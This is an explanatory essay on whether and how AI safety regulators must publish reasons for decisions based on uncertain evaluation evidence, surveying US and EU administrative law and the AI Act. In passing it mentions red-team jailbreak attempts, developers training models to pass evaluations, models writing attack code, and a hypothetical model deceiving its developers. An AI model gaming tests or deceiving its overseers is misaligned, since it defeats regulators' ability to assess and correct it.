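# Reason-Giving Obligations for AI Safety Regulators When the Evidence Is Uncertain

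## What a duty to give reasons is and why AI evaluations make it difficult

A reason-giving duty is a legal obligation on a public authority to explain its decisions, usually in public. These duties are common in administrative law, which governs how government agencies use their powers, and they apply to decisions as different as ending a person's welfare payments and limiting a pollutant. Governments now also decide whether a company may release an AI model, who can use it, and whether the company must withdraw it. No study has measured how a duty to publish reasons affects an AI regulator, so it is unknown whether one would improve these decisions. It could make officials more careful, and it could also lead them to rely on evidence that is easy to write down but a poor guide to risk.

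On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, and the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

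### Who explains, to whom, and how fully

In *Reasoned Administration*, the legal scholar Mashaw (2007) sorted officials' explanations by direction. Officials explain themselves upward to superiors, politicians and courts, who can make things difficult for an official who explains badly. They explain themselves sideways to other agencies whose cooperation they need, and downward to the general public and the person or company that the decision affects. This last group has no power over the official, which may be why lawmakers thought it necessary to give them a right to reasons. Mashaw added that politicians and courts also benefit from the right, because an affected company has a strong motive to point out mistakes.

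An AI regulator would be writing for all of these readers at once. A company's engineers could follow an argument about how testers prompted a model, but most judges and legislators could not, and would probably look for something they could check.

Formally, the law requires only modest detail when officials give reasons. *Article 296*, a clause in one of the European Union's founding treaties, requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. The US Administrative Procedure Act, which appears in govinfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, requires agencies to include a "concise general statement" of basis and purpose with a general rule. An agency that denies a written application must normally give the applicant a brief statement of the grounds. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 welfare case that Mashaw discusses, the Supreme Court held that when a person has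 a right to a hearing, the official should state the reasons and indicate the evidence, but need not write a full opinion.

One stricter rule already covers AI models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), on market surveillance of products, requires any measure an authority takes to "state the exact grounds on which it is based". The authority must send the measure to the company without delay and explain how, and by when, the company can challenge it. Article 94 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 94*, extends these rights to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The rule does not require the authority to publish its grounds.

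The timing of reasons also matters, because officials who must write them before deciding can still change their minds, while reasons written afterwards may do little more than defend a settled choice. The company must normally have at least ten working days to comment before the authority decides. In an urgent case the authority may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review what it did. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also allows the European Commission to keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure, based on an initial finding that the provider has broken the AI Act and before any formal proceedings open.

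If an agency gives poor reasons, the consequences depend on reasonableness review, in which a court or other body checks whether the stated reasons adequately support the decision. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* explains that American courts must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary and capricious". A court that finds the explanation inadequate will often send the decision back to the agency. Judges have disagreed over whether the decision may stay in force in the meantime, a dispute covered by the administrative law blog Notice & Comment. Some decisions are exempt from review, including those that a statute leaves wholly to the agency's discretion. For these, the duty depends on good habits inside the agency and criticism from outside it.

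### Regulators' reasons and developers' disclosures

AI laws already require companies to publish and report a good deal, but these requirements are not a duty to give reasons. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, sets out the main ones. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risk, and a developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice, one way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, commit to evaluating their models and reporting serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose duties much like California's from the start of 2027.

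In all of these, a company accounts for its own conduct. A regulator's reasons would have to explain why the authority, having considered the company's material and any other evidence, concluded that the law allowed or required its decision. A country can have extensive company disclosure without regulators giving reasons for their decisions. Anthropic had published an account of Fable 5's safeguards at launch, but the order against the model still arrived without specifics.

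The safety case is the document that looks most like a regulator's reasons. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) use the term for a report that uses claims and evidence to show why a system poses no unacceptable risk when people use it in a particular way. Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The developer writes the case, someone independent reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a company board or a regulator reads it. A regulator that approves a model on the strength of a safety case still has to explain why the case convinced it. Adopting the developer's conclusion without explanation would be risky, because critics have long argued that safety cases are hard to write well and hard to review, and so give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues accept that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though most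 practitioners think it does.

### From a test result to a decision

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, especially skills that could cause serious harm, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. A risk assessment is a judgment of how likely and how severe the harm from releasing the model would be. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, complain that people often conflate the two. An evaluation result is one input to the assessment, which also depends on who will have access to the model, what safeguards are in place and how many people would want to misuse it.

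Buhl and colleagues sketch how a developer could argue that a model is safe enough. The developer starts from an objective. In their illustration, the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million per year. No test can measure such a probability directly, so the developer argues that the model lacks the skills to do that much damage. It breaks this claim into red lines, levels of dangerous capability that the model must not cross, and consults experts on where to draw them. It then runs evaluations to show that the model stays below each one. Because users may get more out of a model than testers did, the developer leaves a margin for a year's expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and for some further training.

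That margin exists partly because elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability during testing, may fall short. A low score after weak elicitation may reflect the testing more than the model. A separate problem is validity, the degree to which a test measures what the decision depends on. A model could do badly on a test of cybersecurity knowledge and still be useful to an attacker, or do well on it and add nothing to what attackers already have. In its reasons, a regulator would have to justify each step from "the score was below the line" to "the risk is acceptable."

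The last step is the use of a legal power. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may also ask for protective measures if its own evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. Yet the Act gives very little guidance on what makes a good evaluation. El Filali and Bedar point out that providers must use standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, while practitioners still disagree about what those are. European officials must therefore give exact grounds for their decisions even though the field has no agreed standard for evaluations.

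### Legible evidence and expert judgment

Legible evidence is evidence an outsider can read and check without special expertise, such as a test score or a threshold. The clearest example in AI testing is a multiple-choice exam, which software marks using the probability the model gives each answer letter. El Filali and Bedar describe this method as cheap, deterministic and easy to reproduce, but warn that it can overstate a model's ability by rewarding familiarity with the format.

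Expert judgment is an assessment based on experience or combined impressions that is hard to set out step by step. Red-teaming, in which specialists try to make a model misbehave or get round its safeguards, relies heavily on it. Anthropic said that its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable 5's safeguards, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. A reader can check the number of hours, but judging how reassuring the result is requires knowing how good the testers were, how close they came and what they did not have time to try.

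Legible evidence can be strong. El Filali and Bedar praise SWE-bench, a coding test built from real bug reports, because fixing bugs is everyday work for programmers. Its scores are easy to read and tell an employer something useful. Experts, meanwhile, can be tired, overconfident or biased towards whoever is paying. Legible evidence and expert judgment also overlap more than their definitions suggest, since experts choose the red lines against which developers compare their scores, and evaluators use expert ratings to check whether cheaper automated measures are reliable.

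Secrecy makes the choice harder. A full account of how a red team got a model to write working attack code would help attackers, whereas a score reveals little. The American rules on publishing agency orders exempt properly classified material and trade secrets, as the older text in the Bureau of Land Management's *Administrative Procedure Act* shows. In EU proceedings that may end in a fine, a few named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see documents that the company receives only with redactions. Such arrangements may let a specialist test the real grounds for a decision, but the public version will still tend to be limited to what is safe to publish.

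### Discipline or substitution

The case for a duty to give reasons is that it guards against careless or biased decisions. An official who must set down the evidence and connect it to a conclusion has to examine it, and may discover that the conclusion does not follow. The duty also makes it harder to act on a grudge. In Mashaw's similar reading of the American hearing cases, the statement of reasons is meant to ensure that the hearing was not a charade. El Filali and Bedar argue that without traceable evaluation records, accountability at AI companies is reduced to informal judgment and justification after the fact.

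The rival hypothesis, substitution, is that officials give evidence more weight than it deserves when it is easy to defend in writing. For example, an official may have a reassuring test score and a worried red team. The worry is hard to put into a paragraph that a judge will accept, so the official bases the decision on the score. Substitution can also make officials too cautious, because one recorded instance of a model writing harmful code is vivid and easy to cite, even if specialists think it changes nothing. Relying on a score is not wrong in itself, since a good test should carry weight. To detect substitution, a researcher therefore needs an independent measure of how informative each piece of evidence was, which is often missing in AI.

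Both hypotheses can be true at once. Suppose an authority makes 100 decisions and gets 20 wrong because nobody read the files properly. A duty to give reasons cuts those careless errors to 8, but in 5 other cases officials who would have listened to their experts now follow a misleading score. Total errors fall from 20 to 13, even though the duty has also caused substitution. Whether the decisions are better overall depends on how much harm each error does. If the 12 corrected errors were needless delays and the 5 new ones allowed the release of dangerous models, the authority may do more harm despite making fewer errors.

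### Three meanings of "improve"

Researchers have studied at least three kinds of improvement, and a gain in one need not bring a gain in the others.

Accuracy is whether the judgment matches the facts. For an AI regulator, it would mean that the models it restricts are more dangerous than the ones it allows. This is the hardest of the three to observe, because a regulator that blocks a model never learns what would have happened if the model had been released, and a release may go well because the model was safe or because of luck.

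Fidelity to the statute's purpose means that the authority used its power for the ends the legislature had in mind. An agency that withdraws a dangerous model because a minister dislikes the company is accurate about the danger but unfaithful to the statute's purpose. Courts reviewing for reasonableness mostly check fidelity, because judges can compare stated reasons with a statute far more easily than they can estimate the risk of a cyberattack.

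Public trust is whether people accept the decision and the body that made it. A well-written explanation might raise trust in a bad decision, so there is reason to be wary of treating trust as proof that a decision is good.

Mashaw would add that the duty has value apart from its results. He argued that exercising power over people without giving them reasons treats them as mere objects and denies them the standing of rational citizens. On that view, a regulator would owe a company and its users an explanation even if writing it improved nothing. The argument is little help with the practical difficulty, which is how a regulator should explain a decision when the evidence is weak.

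### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Laws and court rulings establish what authorities must explain, but not how officials behave when they explain it. Laboratory experiments come closest to isolating the effect of having to give reasons, because researchers can randomly assign people to justify their judgments and then compare the answers with a known truth. The experiments can also separate process accountability, where people expect to justify how they reached a judgment, from outcome accountability, where they expect others to judge them by the result. But the tasks are usually short and the stakes low. Experiments with judges and officials study people who write reasons as part of their job, but often with invented case files.

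Natural experiments compare decisions at real agencies that were subject to a duty to give reasons with similar decisions that were not. Researchers must rely on the outcomes the agency recorded, which may reflect speed or success in court more than accuracy. Health and environmental regulators offer the closest scientific parallel because they have spent decades defending decisions about uncertain hazards, but nobody can rerun those decisions without the duty. The AI decisions of 2026 concern the right subject, but they are too few and were made under too much pressure to measure an effect.

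## What the law requires authorities to explain, and how courts treat uncertain science

The US Administrative Procedure Act requires only a short statement of reasons, but courts have developed a much more demanding test. They did so in cases about cars, petrol and nuclear waste, where agencies had to decide before scientists agreed. European courts developed similar rules in a different way. Courts have had few chances to apply either body of law to the safety of AI models, so its consequences for AI are partly a prediction.

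### What an American agency has to explain

The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had required carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts, which protect passengers without any action by them. It dropped the requirement in 1981. Most manufacturers planned to fit automatic belts that could be detached, and the agency thought so many people would detach them that it could not reliably predict even a five-percentage-point rise in seatbelt use. Insurers challenged the decision and won in the Supreme Court.

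The Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made." A decision will normally fail if the agency relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, contradicted its own evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise. Judges may not replace the agency's judgment with their own, and they should uphold a poorly written decision if they can reasonably follow the agency's thinking.

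The agency's worst mistake was that its explanation never discussed requiring airbags. They were the obvious alternative if people would detach the belts, and the agency itself had found them effective. The Court did not expect agencies to discuss every conceivable alternative, but airbags were already part of the rule this agency was abandoning. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by withdrawing a model over one dangerous skill without explaining why it had not limited access to vetted customers, especially if the company had offered to do that.

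Courts apply the same test whether an agency imposes a safety rule or removes one, but in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the Supreme Court presumed that judges cannot review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action. A regulator that restricted a model would therefore have to defend its reasons in court, while one that looked at the same evidence and did nothing usually would not.

### Reasons supplied after the fact

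The lawyers defending the seatbelt decision told the Court that airbags might cause problems in small cars and provoke public opposition. The Court refused to consider these points because the agency had not relied on them when it made the decision.

This rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery*. The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let the managers of a utility company benefit from shares they bought while the company was reorganising. It based the refusal on court-made rules about the duties of company officers. In 1943 the Supreme Court found that those rules did not support the refusal, and it would not uphold the decision on grounds the agency had not given. The agency then reached the same result based on its own experience of reorganisations, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947.

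The *Chenery* rule gives an AI regulator a reason to write down what actually persuaded it. Suppose officials restrict a model because a red team alarmed them, but their published reasons mention only a test score. If the company shows that the test was faulty, the government cannot then defend the decision by citing the red team's concerns. Some officials would respond to the rule by including those concerns in their published reasons. Others might omit them because they expect a judge to distrust them, and hope that the score holds up.

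### Acting before there is proof

In the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol in steps over five years. The Clean Air Act let it control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and manufacturers argued that this required proof of actual harm. Such proof was very hard to get because people also absorbed lead from food, and some children from peeling paint, and lead in the blood had the same effect whatever its source. The EPA had concluded that it could not identify the precise amount of airborne lead that would endanger health.

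In *Ethyl Corporation, Petitioner, v. Environmental Protection Agency, Respondent* (1976), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the EPA's order by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that a town can be in danger from a hurricane and come through unharmed, so a statute about endangerment must let regulators act on a "significant risk of harm" before any harm occurs. The judges also noted that the EPA's final health document had candidly discussed the studies on both sides. They did not require step-by-step proof of cause and effect in these circumstances.

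Two judges in the majority disagreed about whether courts should review the science behind an agency's decision. Chief Judge Bazelon thought that judges without technical training should check only whether the agency had followed a fair and open procedure. Judge Leventhal answered that Congress had given courts the job of reviewing the substance too, so judges had to learn enough science to do it. In an AI case, a judge who shared Bazelon's view would mainly ask whether the company had seen the test results and had a chance to respond, while one who shared Leventhal's would also ask whether the tests were sound.

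*Ethyl* carries over to AI only in part. The decision depended on the wording of the statute, and nobody disputed that lead is toxic in high concentrations or that cars emitted most of the lead in the air. With an AI model, the parties may dispute whether the model can cause the harm at all.

### Uncertainty is not an explanation by itself

An agency can also cite uncertainty as a reason to do nothing or to undo a rule. In *State Farm*, the Court accepted that an agency may drop a safety standard because of serious doubts about whether it works, even without direct evidence for that conclusion. But the agency could not merely recite the words "substantial uncertainty"; it had to explain the evidence it had and why it was acting before looking for more.

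The Court left the reading of that evidence to the agency's experts. Surveys had found that people in cars with automatic belts wore them more than twice as often as people in cars with manual ones. The agency discounted the surveys because the cars with automatic belts would not start with the belt undone and their buyers were not typical. But the Court faulted the agency for not considering that an automatic belt keeps working once someone reattaches it. Between 20% and 50% of motorists already wore belts some of the time, so there were grounds to expect that these people would wear automatic belts much more often. Four justices thought the agency had explained itself well enough on this point.

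A court would probably be reluctant to overrule testers who believed that a benchmark was a poor guide to real cyberattacks. It would probably be less patient with a regulator that blocked or released a model merely because the science of evaluation was immature.

Less than three weeks before *State Farm*, the Court had been much more lenient with an agency in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would release nothing into the environment, though its staff had acknowledged in their reports that nobody could rigorously verify this. The Court upheld the assumption without dissent, holding that judges must generally be at their "most deferential" when an agency is making predictions "at the frontiers of science."

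The nuclear regulator had, however, explained a good deal. It had identified its main worry, that water might enter a salt repository through a geological fault, a meteor strike or human intrusion, and given reasons for thinking this unlikely. It had also built caution into other parts of the same calculation by assuming that the waste containers would corrode before the site closed and that all the volatile material would escape. An AI regulator that wanted similar treatment from the courts could describe what its evaluations might have missed and show that it had left a margin for this, much as developers allow for a year of better prompting.

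Lawyers disagree about which of these two 1983 rulings is the better guide. Gersen and Vermeule (2016), in *Thin Rationality Review*, found that agencies had lost only five of the 64 cases since the Supreme Court's 1982 term in which the Court ruled on a claim that an agency acted arbitrarily. They therefore treat *Baltimore Gas* as the norm and *State Farm* as the exception. Adler (2021), in *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny*, describes judicial deference as arguably at its peak on scientific and technical matters, although his subtitle adds that it is sometimes "not so super."

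The Supreme Court chooses which cases to hear, so an agency should not expect the 92% win rate there to hold in other courts. Gersen and Vermeule report that agencies did somewhat worse in the D.C. Circuit, though they call the data sketchy. They add that some of what experts know is hard to convey to outsiders and gets distorted in the process, so an agency may struggle to explain even a well-reasoned decision to a judge. They want courts to allow for this. That would help a regulator that relied on its testers' impressions, but it is only a proposal, and a judge might not follow it.

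### Supreme Court rulings in 2024 and 2025

For 40 years, American courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They still defer to agencies on factual findings and on policy choices that Congress has left to the agencies. If Congress gave an agency power over AI models that pose an "unreasonable risk," judges would normally decide what the phrase covers and how much freedom it gives the agency. The agency's experts would assess how dangerous a particular model was.

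A day before that ruling, in *Ohio v. EPA*, five justices put an air pollution plan on hold. The EPA had worked out emission limits for 23 states together, but court orders then took 12 of those states out of the plan, and the majority thought the agency had probably failed to explain why the limits still made sense for the rest. The four dissenters argued that the EPA's method did not depend on how many states took part. Evidence about AI changes quickly, so the same problem could easily arise after a company strengthens a safeguard or replaces a model. The regulator might have to explain why reasons written for the old version still apply.

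The Court was much more relaxed in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A lower court had rejected the environmental review of an 88-mile railway in Utah because the agency had not fully studied the oil drilling and refining that the line might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the agency has wide freedom to decide how far such a study should go and that judges should ask whether its action was reasonable and reasonably explained. Earlier that year, the justices had also largely sided with the Food and Drug Administration over its refusal to authorise flavoured vaping products. The recent rulings leave agencies with a lot of freedom on technical questions, less on what their statutes mean, and some risk of losing in court over a single gap in an explanation.

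### The European rule on reasons and precaution

In the EU, the duty to state reasons comes from the treaty clause already described and covers all binding acts. Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights adds a personal right to good administration, which requires EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions, hear people before taking individual measures that would harm them, and let them see their own files. The Court of Justice held in *Commission v Sytraval* (1998) that the reasons must allow the people affected to understand why the institution acted and judges to review the act, but need not cover every relevant point of fact and law. The court can annul a decision solely because its reasons are inadequate.

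Neither provision gives the public a right to read the reasons for every decision. When a decision is addressed to one company, the treaty requires the institution to notify that company but generally no one else.

*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99, 2002) is the European case that bears most directly on uncertain science. Farmers were giving animals low doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to make them grow faster. In 1998 the Council, which represents the governments of the EU member states, withdrew permission for this use because it feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health, and Pfizer, the manufacturer, argued that the ban lacked proof.

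The Court of First Instance, now the General Court, upheld the ban. EU institutions may take precautions before the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent, but they may not act on conjecture without scientific support. They must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. The judges then look only for a manifest error, a misuse of power or a clear overstepping of the institution's discretion. An institution may reject the advice of its scientific committee, but it must give reasons that are at least as scientific as the advice.

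An AI regulator would have to distinguish precaution from conjecture. If testers had prompted a model to write working attack code, the regulator would probably have enough data to act, even if nobody had yet used the model in an attack. An argument that the model might one day deceive its developers would look much more like conjecture if no test had shown similar behavior. The rule about expert advice would apply to both cautious and permissive decisions. A regulator that overruled its scientists could not justify doing so with a test score if the scientists had already explained why the score was misleading.

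### The UK has no general duty

British common law does not impose a general duty to give reasons for administrative decisions, as the House of Lords confirmed in *Ex parte Doody* (1993). However, many statutes require reasons, and courts sometimes find that fairness does too. In *Doody*, the Lords held that the Home Secretary had to tell life prisoners why he had set the minimum time they would spend in prison.

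Judges have been reluctant to extend this to expert assessments. In another 1993 case, the Institute of Dental Surgery challenged a research rating that had cost it funding. The court held that the rating body did not have to give reasons, largely because the rating was a matter of academic judgment. This approach does not push experts to invent tidy reasons for an overall impression, but the organisation they assessed has little chance of finding out whether they formed it carelessly.

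The duty to explain is stricter when officials depart from advice. In *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017) the Supreme Court held that councillors should have explained why they allowed a large development in protected countryside after their own planning officers had recommended major changes to it. Britain has no dedicated statute on frontier AI, so an order against a model would have to rest on some other power. Whether a minister had to explain the order would depend on that power and on the circumstances.

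### What the AI Act requires the Commission to explain

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over the most advanced AI models on 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, its AI Office had spent the previous year in informal talks with providers, and it regards these "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice. A dialogue need not end in a formal decision, so if a company quietly changes a safeguard or delays a release after talking to officials, the Commission may never have to write reasons that a court or the public could examine.

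The formal process starts with classification. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the provider of a model with high-impact capabilities must notify the Commission within two weeks. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold is easy to apply but is a fairly weak indicator of danger. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission must reject arguments that are not "sufficiently substantiated". The Commission can therefore rely on the presumption unless the provider rebuts it.

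The Commission may also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, using criteria in an annex to the Act. The company can ask it to reconsider after six months, but only with "objective, detailed and new reasons". Article 52 does not specify what the Commission must explain, so the general treaty duty to give reasons applies. The Commission must publish a list of the designated models, but the article does not require it to publish its reasons for including each one.

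A panel of independent scientists can also warn the AI Office about a model. Under *Article 90*, its alert must be "duly reasoned" and describe the relevant facts. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must support the alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The Commission may then investigate, but Article 90 does not require it to answer the panel or explain a decision to do nothing. The *Pfizer* rule would apply only if the Commission adopted a formal act that contradicted the panel.

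Lawmakers have been stricter about inaction on AI systems, meaning products built on models. A national authority can ask the AI Office to act against a system that only the Office supervises. According to a recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Office should reply within four months that it intends to use its powers or give its reasons for not doing so. A similar deadline for panel alerts would be easy to add.

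During an investigation, the duty also depends on what the Commission requests. When it asks a provider for documents, Article 91 requires it to state the legal basis and purpose of the request. When it asks for access to the model itself, Article 92 also requires it to give reasons, which makes sense because access can extend to source code.

The most serious steps are the measures that the European Commission can request under Article 93. It can request protective measures only if an evaluation has first raised serious concern, but a request to withdraw a model only has to be necessary and appropriate. On its face, then, the Act sets a clearer evidential test for the milder measure. Other rules partly make up for this by requiring EU measures to be proportionate and the Commission to give the provider its exact grounds. Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of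 the general-purpose AI model* (2024) shows that the duty to give grounds applies "mutatis mutandis", with whatever changes the different setting requires, so the Commission and the courts still have to work out what counts as exact grounds for a judgment based on red-teaming.

The Court of Justice can review all of the Commission's decisions under the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms. The Act calls Article 93 measures "requests", which leaves some doubt about whether a company could challenge one directly. It probably could, because ignoring a request can lead to a fine.

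### What the company gets to see

Reasons are of limited use to a company that cannot check the evidence behind them. The European Commission dealt with this in its implementing regulation of July 2026, which has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Companies have the fullest rights when the Commission is considering a fine. *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and requires the Commission to send the company its preliminary findings first. The company then has at least 21 days to respond in writing. In addition to the access for outside advisers already described, the company itself can see every document the findings mention, with confidential parts removed.

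A company asked to withdraw its model does not get this procedure. It has only the basic rights to know the exact grounds and to comment, though it could also rely on the Charter's general right of access to its file. The regulation sets out no detailed process for access in that situation. A company that complies at once may therefore see less of the evidence than one that refuses and faces a fine.

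Other rules also limit how well a company can test the Commission's reasons. The Commission may order a company to switch off logging during an evaluation, so that the company cannot track how evaluators use the model and train it to pass the tests. The company may then have to rely on the Commission's account of what the evaluators tried. The right to see the file also excludes the scientific panel's internal documents, so the discussion behind an alert will usually remain private.

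The company's written response may not exceed 50 pages. Annexes that contain only evidence do not count, so tables of results can be as long as is proportionate, but the argument about what those results mean has to fit within the limit. Fifty pages is a fair amount of space, but the limit is more likely to matter in a dispute over elicitation, where the company might need to explain many separate choices by the testers.

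Other companies may have secrets in the file too. A company claiming confidentiality may have to justify each claim and supply a redacted version that briefly describes every redaction. The Commission can reject a claim if it finds an overriding interest in disclosure, but only after giving the company a week to object. These rules govern what the company under investigation can read. The regulation does not require the Commission to publish its final decision, so the public could learn little about the reasons even after a thorough investigation.

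### Export controls and state laws in the United States

If the US Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June 2026 rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department probably did not have to give any specifics. That statute exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the sections on public comment, explaining refusals and judicial review. In practice, neither the *State Farm* test nor the *Chenery* rule applies to those decisions.

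The exemption has limits. The department must offer a hearing on the record before imposing a civil penalty. Under its regulations, officials who intend to refuse an export licence must also state the legal basis and, as far as national security and foreign policy allow, the specific considerations behind the refusal. The applicant has 20 days to respond. The regulations do not appear to set an equivalent requirement for a letter telling a company that it now needs a licence.

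Courts can still hear claims that an order violates the Constitution or plainly exceeds the statute, but these claims are hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that the department had no power to restrict exports to it over alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit held that ordinary review was unavailable and that the company was unlikely to show a sufficiently obvious abuse of power.

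A constitutional claim may get a company more information. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the President had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farm projects on security grounds. The D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and reply to it before losing its property. An AI company could make a similar argument about a model it was already selling, though it would have to show that the government's order took away a property interest. Even if it won, the classified evidence would stay secret, and in a case about cyberattacks most of the evidence might be classified.

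State laws give officials little power to decide whether a model is safe. California's SB 53, for example, does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. The state's Attorney General can ask a court to impose a civil penalty on a developer that breaks the law, but must state the allegations and prove them. The Attorney General does not have to explain a decision not to sue. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on safety incidents, but the information must be anonymous and aggregated, so readers will not learn what officials thought of any particular model. If the office adopts regulations under SB 53, California's general rules on agency procedure will require it to publish a statement of reasons.

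Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act after she and legislators agreed on changes that dropped a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have forced officials to argue in public about what counts as unreasonable. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and report annually, while the Attorney General and the courts will still handle penalties. Neither state has created the kind of decision for which a duty to give reasons would matter most.

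| Decision | Who must receive an explanation | Review |
|---|---|---|
| EU designates a model as posing systemic risk | The provider; the public sees only a list of models | Court of Justice |
| EU scientific panel issues an alert | The AI Office | No direct route for the provider |
| Commission takes no action on an alert | Nobody, under Article 90 | Very limited |
| Commission requests restriction, withdrawal or recall | The provider, with exact grounds | Probably the Court of Justice |
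| Commission fines a provider | The provider, first in preliminary findings | Court of Justice, which can also change the amount |
| US agency restricts a model under a law with no exemption | The affected company, or the public if it makes a general rule | Arbitrary-and-capricious review |
| US Commerce Department restricts a model under export control law | Usually nobody, except in licence refusals and penalty cases | Constitutional claims and plain excess of power |
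| California or New York seeks a penalty | The developer and the court | The court decides the case itself |

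## Theories of when published reasons help and when they distort

Legal rules specify who must explain a decision and to whom, but not how having to explain it affects the decision-makers. Lawyers, economists and philosophers have described several ways in which a duty to give reasons could improve or worsen decisions. They were not writing about AI regulators, and their arguments are mostly theoretical, so the arguments are more useful for identifying possible effects than for estimating their size.

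### Reasons as rules for the next case

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is nearly always more general than the decision it supports. If a regulator blocks a model because the model can write working attack code without expert help, that reason also applies to every later model with the same skill. If the regulator then lets another company release one, it must point to a difference between the two models or admit that it has changed its mind. A good enough reason can outweigh this commitment, but the regulator has to state that reason.

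An official who will be held to a reason in later cases should test it against other cases before publishing it. She might notice that her grounds for blocking a new model would also condemn one that has been on sale for a year without causing problems, and reconsider. Publishing the reason also makes favouritism harder, because a rival company can cite it against the regulator.

A regulator that publishes a reason early commits itself to applying that reason in later cases when it knows least. A rule that fits the first three models may fit the tenth badly. Officials can guard against this by tying their reasons to the particular facts, but then they commit themselves to very little. They can also choose a reason whose reach is easy to predict, such as a score above a threshold. A red team's general unease is hard to turn into a rule, so the commitment that discourages favouritism can also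 encourage officials to substitute measurable reasons for judgments that are harder to state. American law allows some unexplained decisions, such as jury verdicts and most Supreme Court refusals to hear a case, and these set no rule for later cases.

### What readers gain from an explanation

Mashaw thinks that American law values reasons too narrowly. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the procedure the government owes a person depends on what the person stands to lose, how much extra procedure would reduce the risk of error, and what it would cost the government. A judge convinced that written reasons did not prevent errors could use that test to stop requiring them. Mashaw's argument from respect would still apply, because it does not depend on whether reasons prevent errors.

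If a regulator explains its decisions out of respect for the people affected, it has to give its real reasons. Mashaw draws on the philosopher John Gardner, who warned that people who fit their reasons to each audience start to look incoherent even to themselves. An official who gives a company an invented reason is not treating anyone as a rational agent, however convincing the reason sounds. A short statement might be enough, for example that the testers were worried, that nobody could settle the question in time, and that the regulator preferred to wait. But the regulator also has obligations to people outside the case. If explaining its decisions led it to allow the release of more dangerous models, a potential victim would probably prefer that it decide well, even if it explained less.

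Stephenson (2006), in *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review*, found a benefit of giving reasons that does not depend on anyone understanding them. The paper concerns "hard look" review, a demanding form of reasonableness review developed by American courts. Stephenson assumed, for the sake of argument, that judges can learn nothing from the content of an agency's reasons. Judges can still see roughly how much work the agency put into them.

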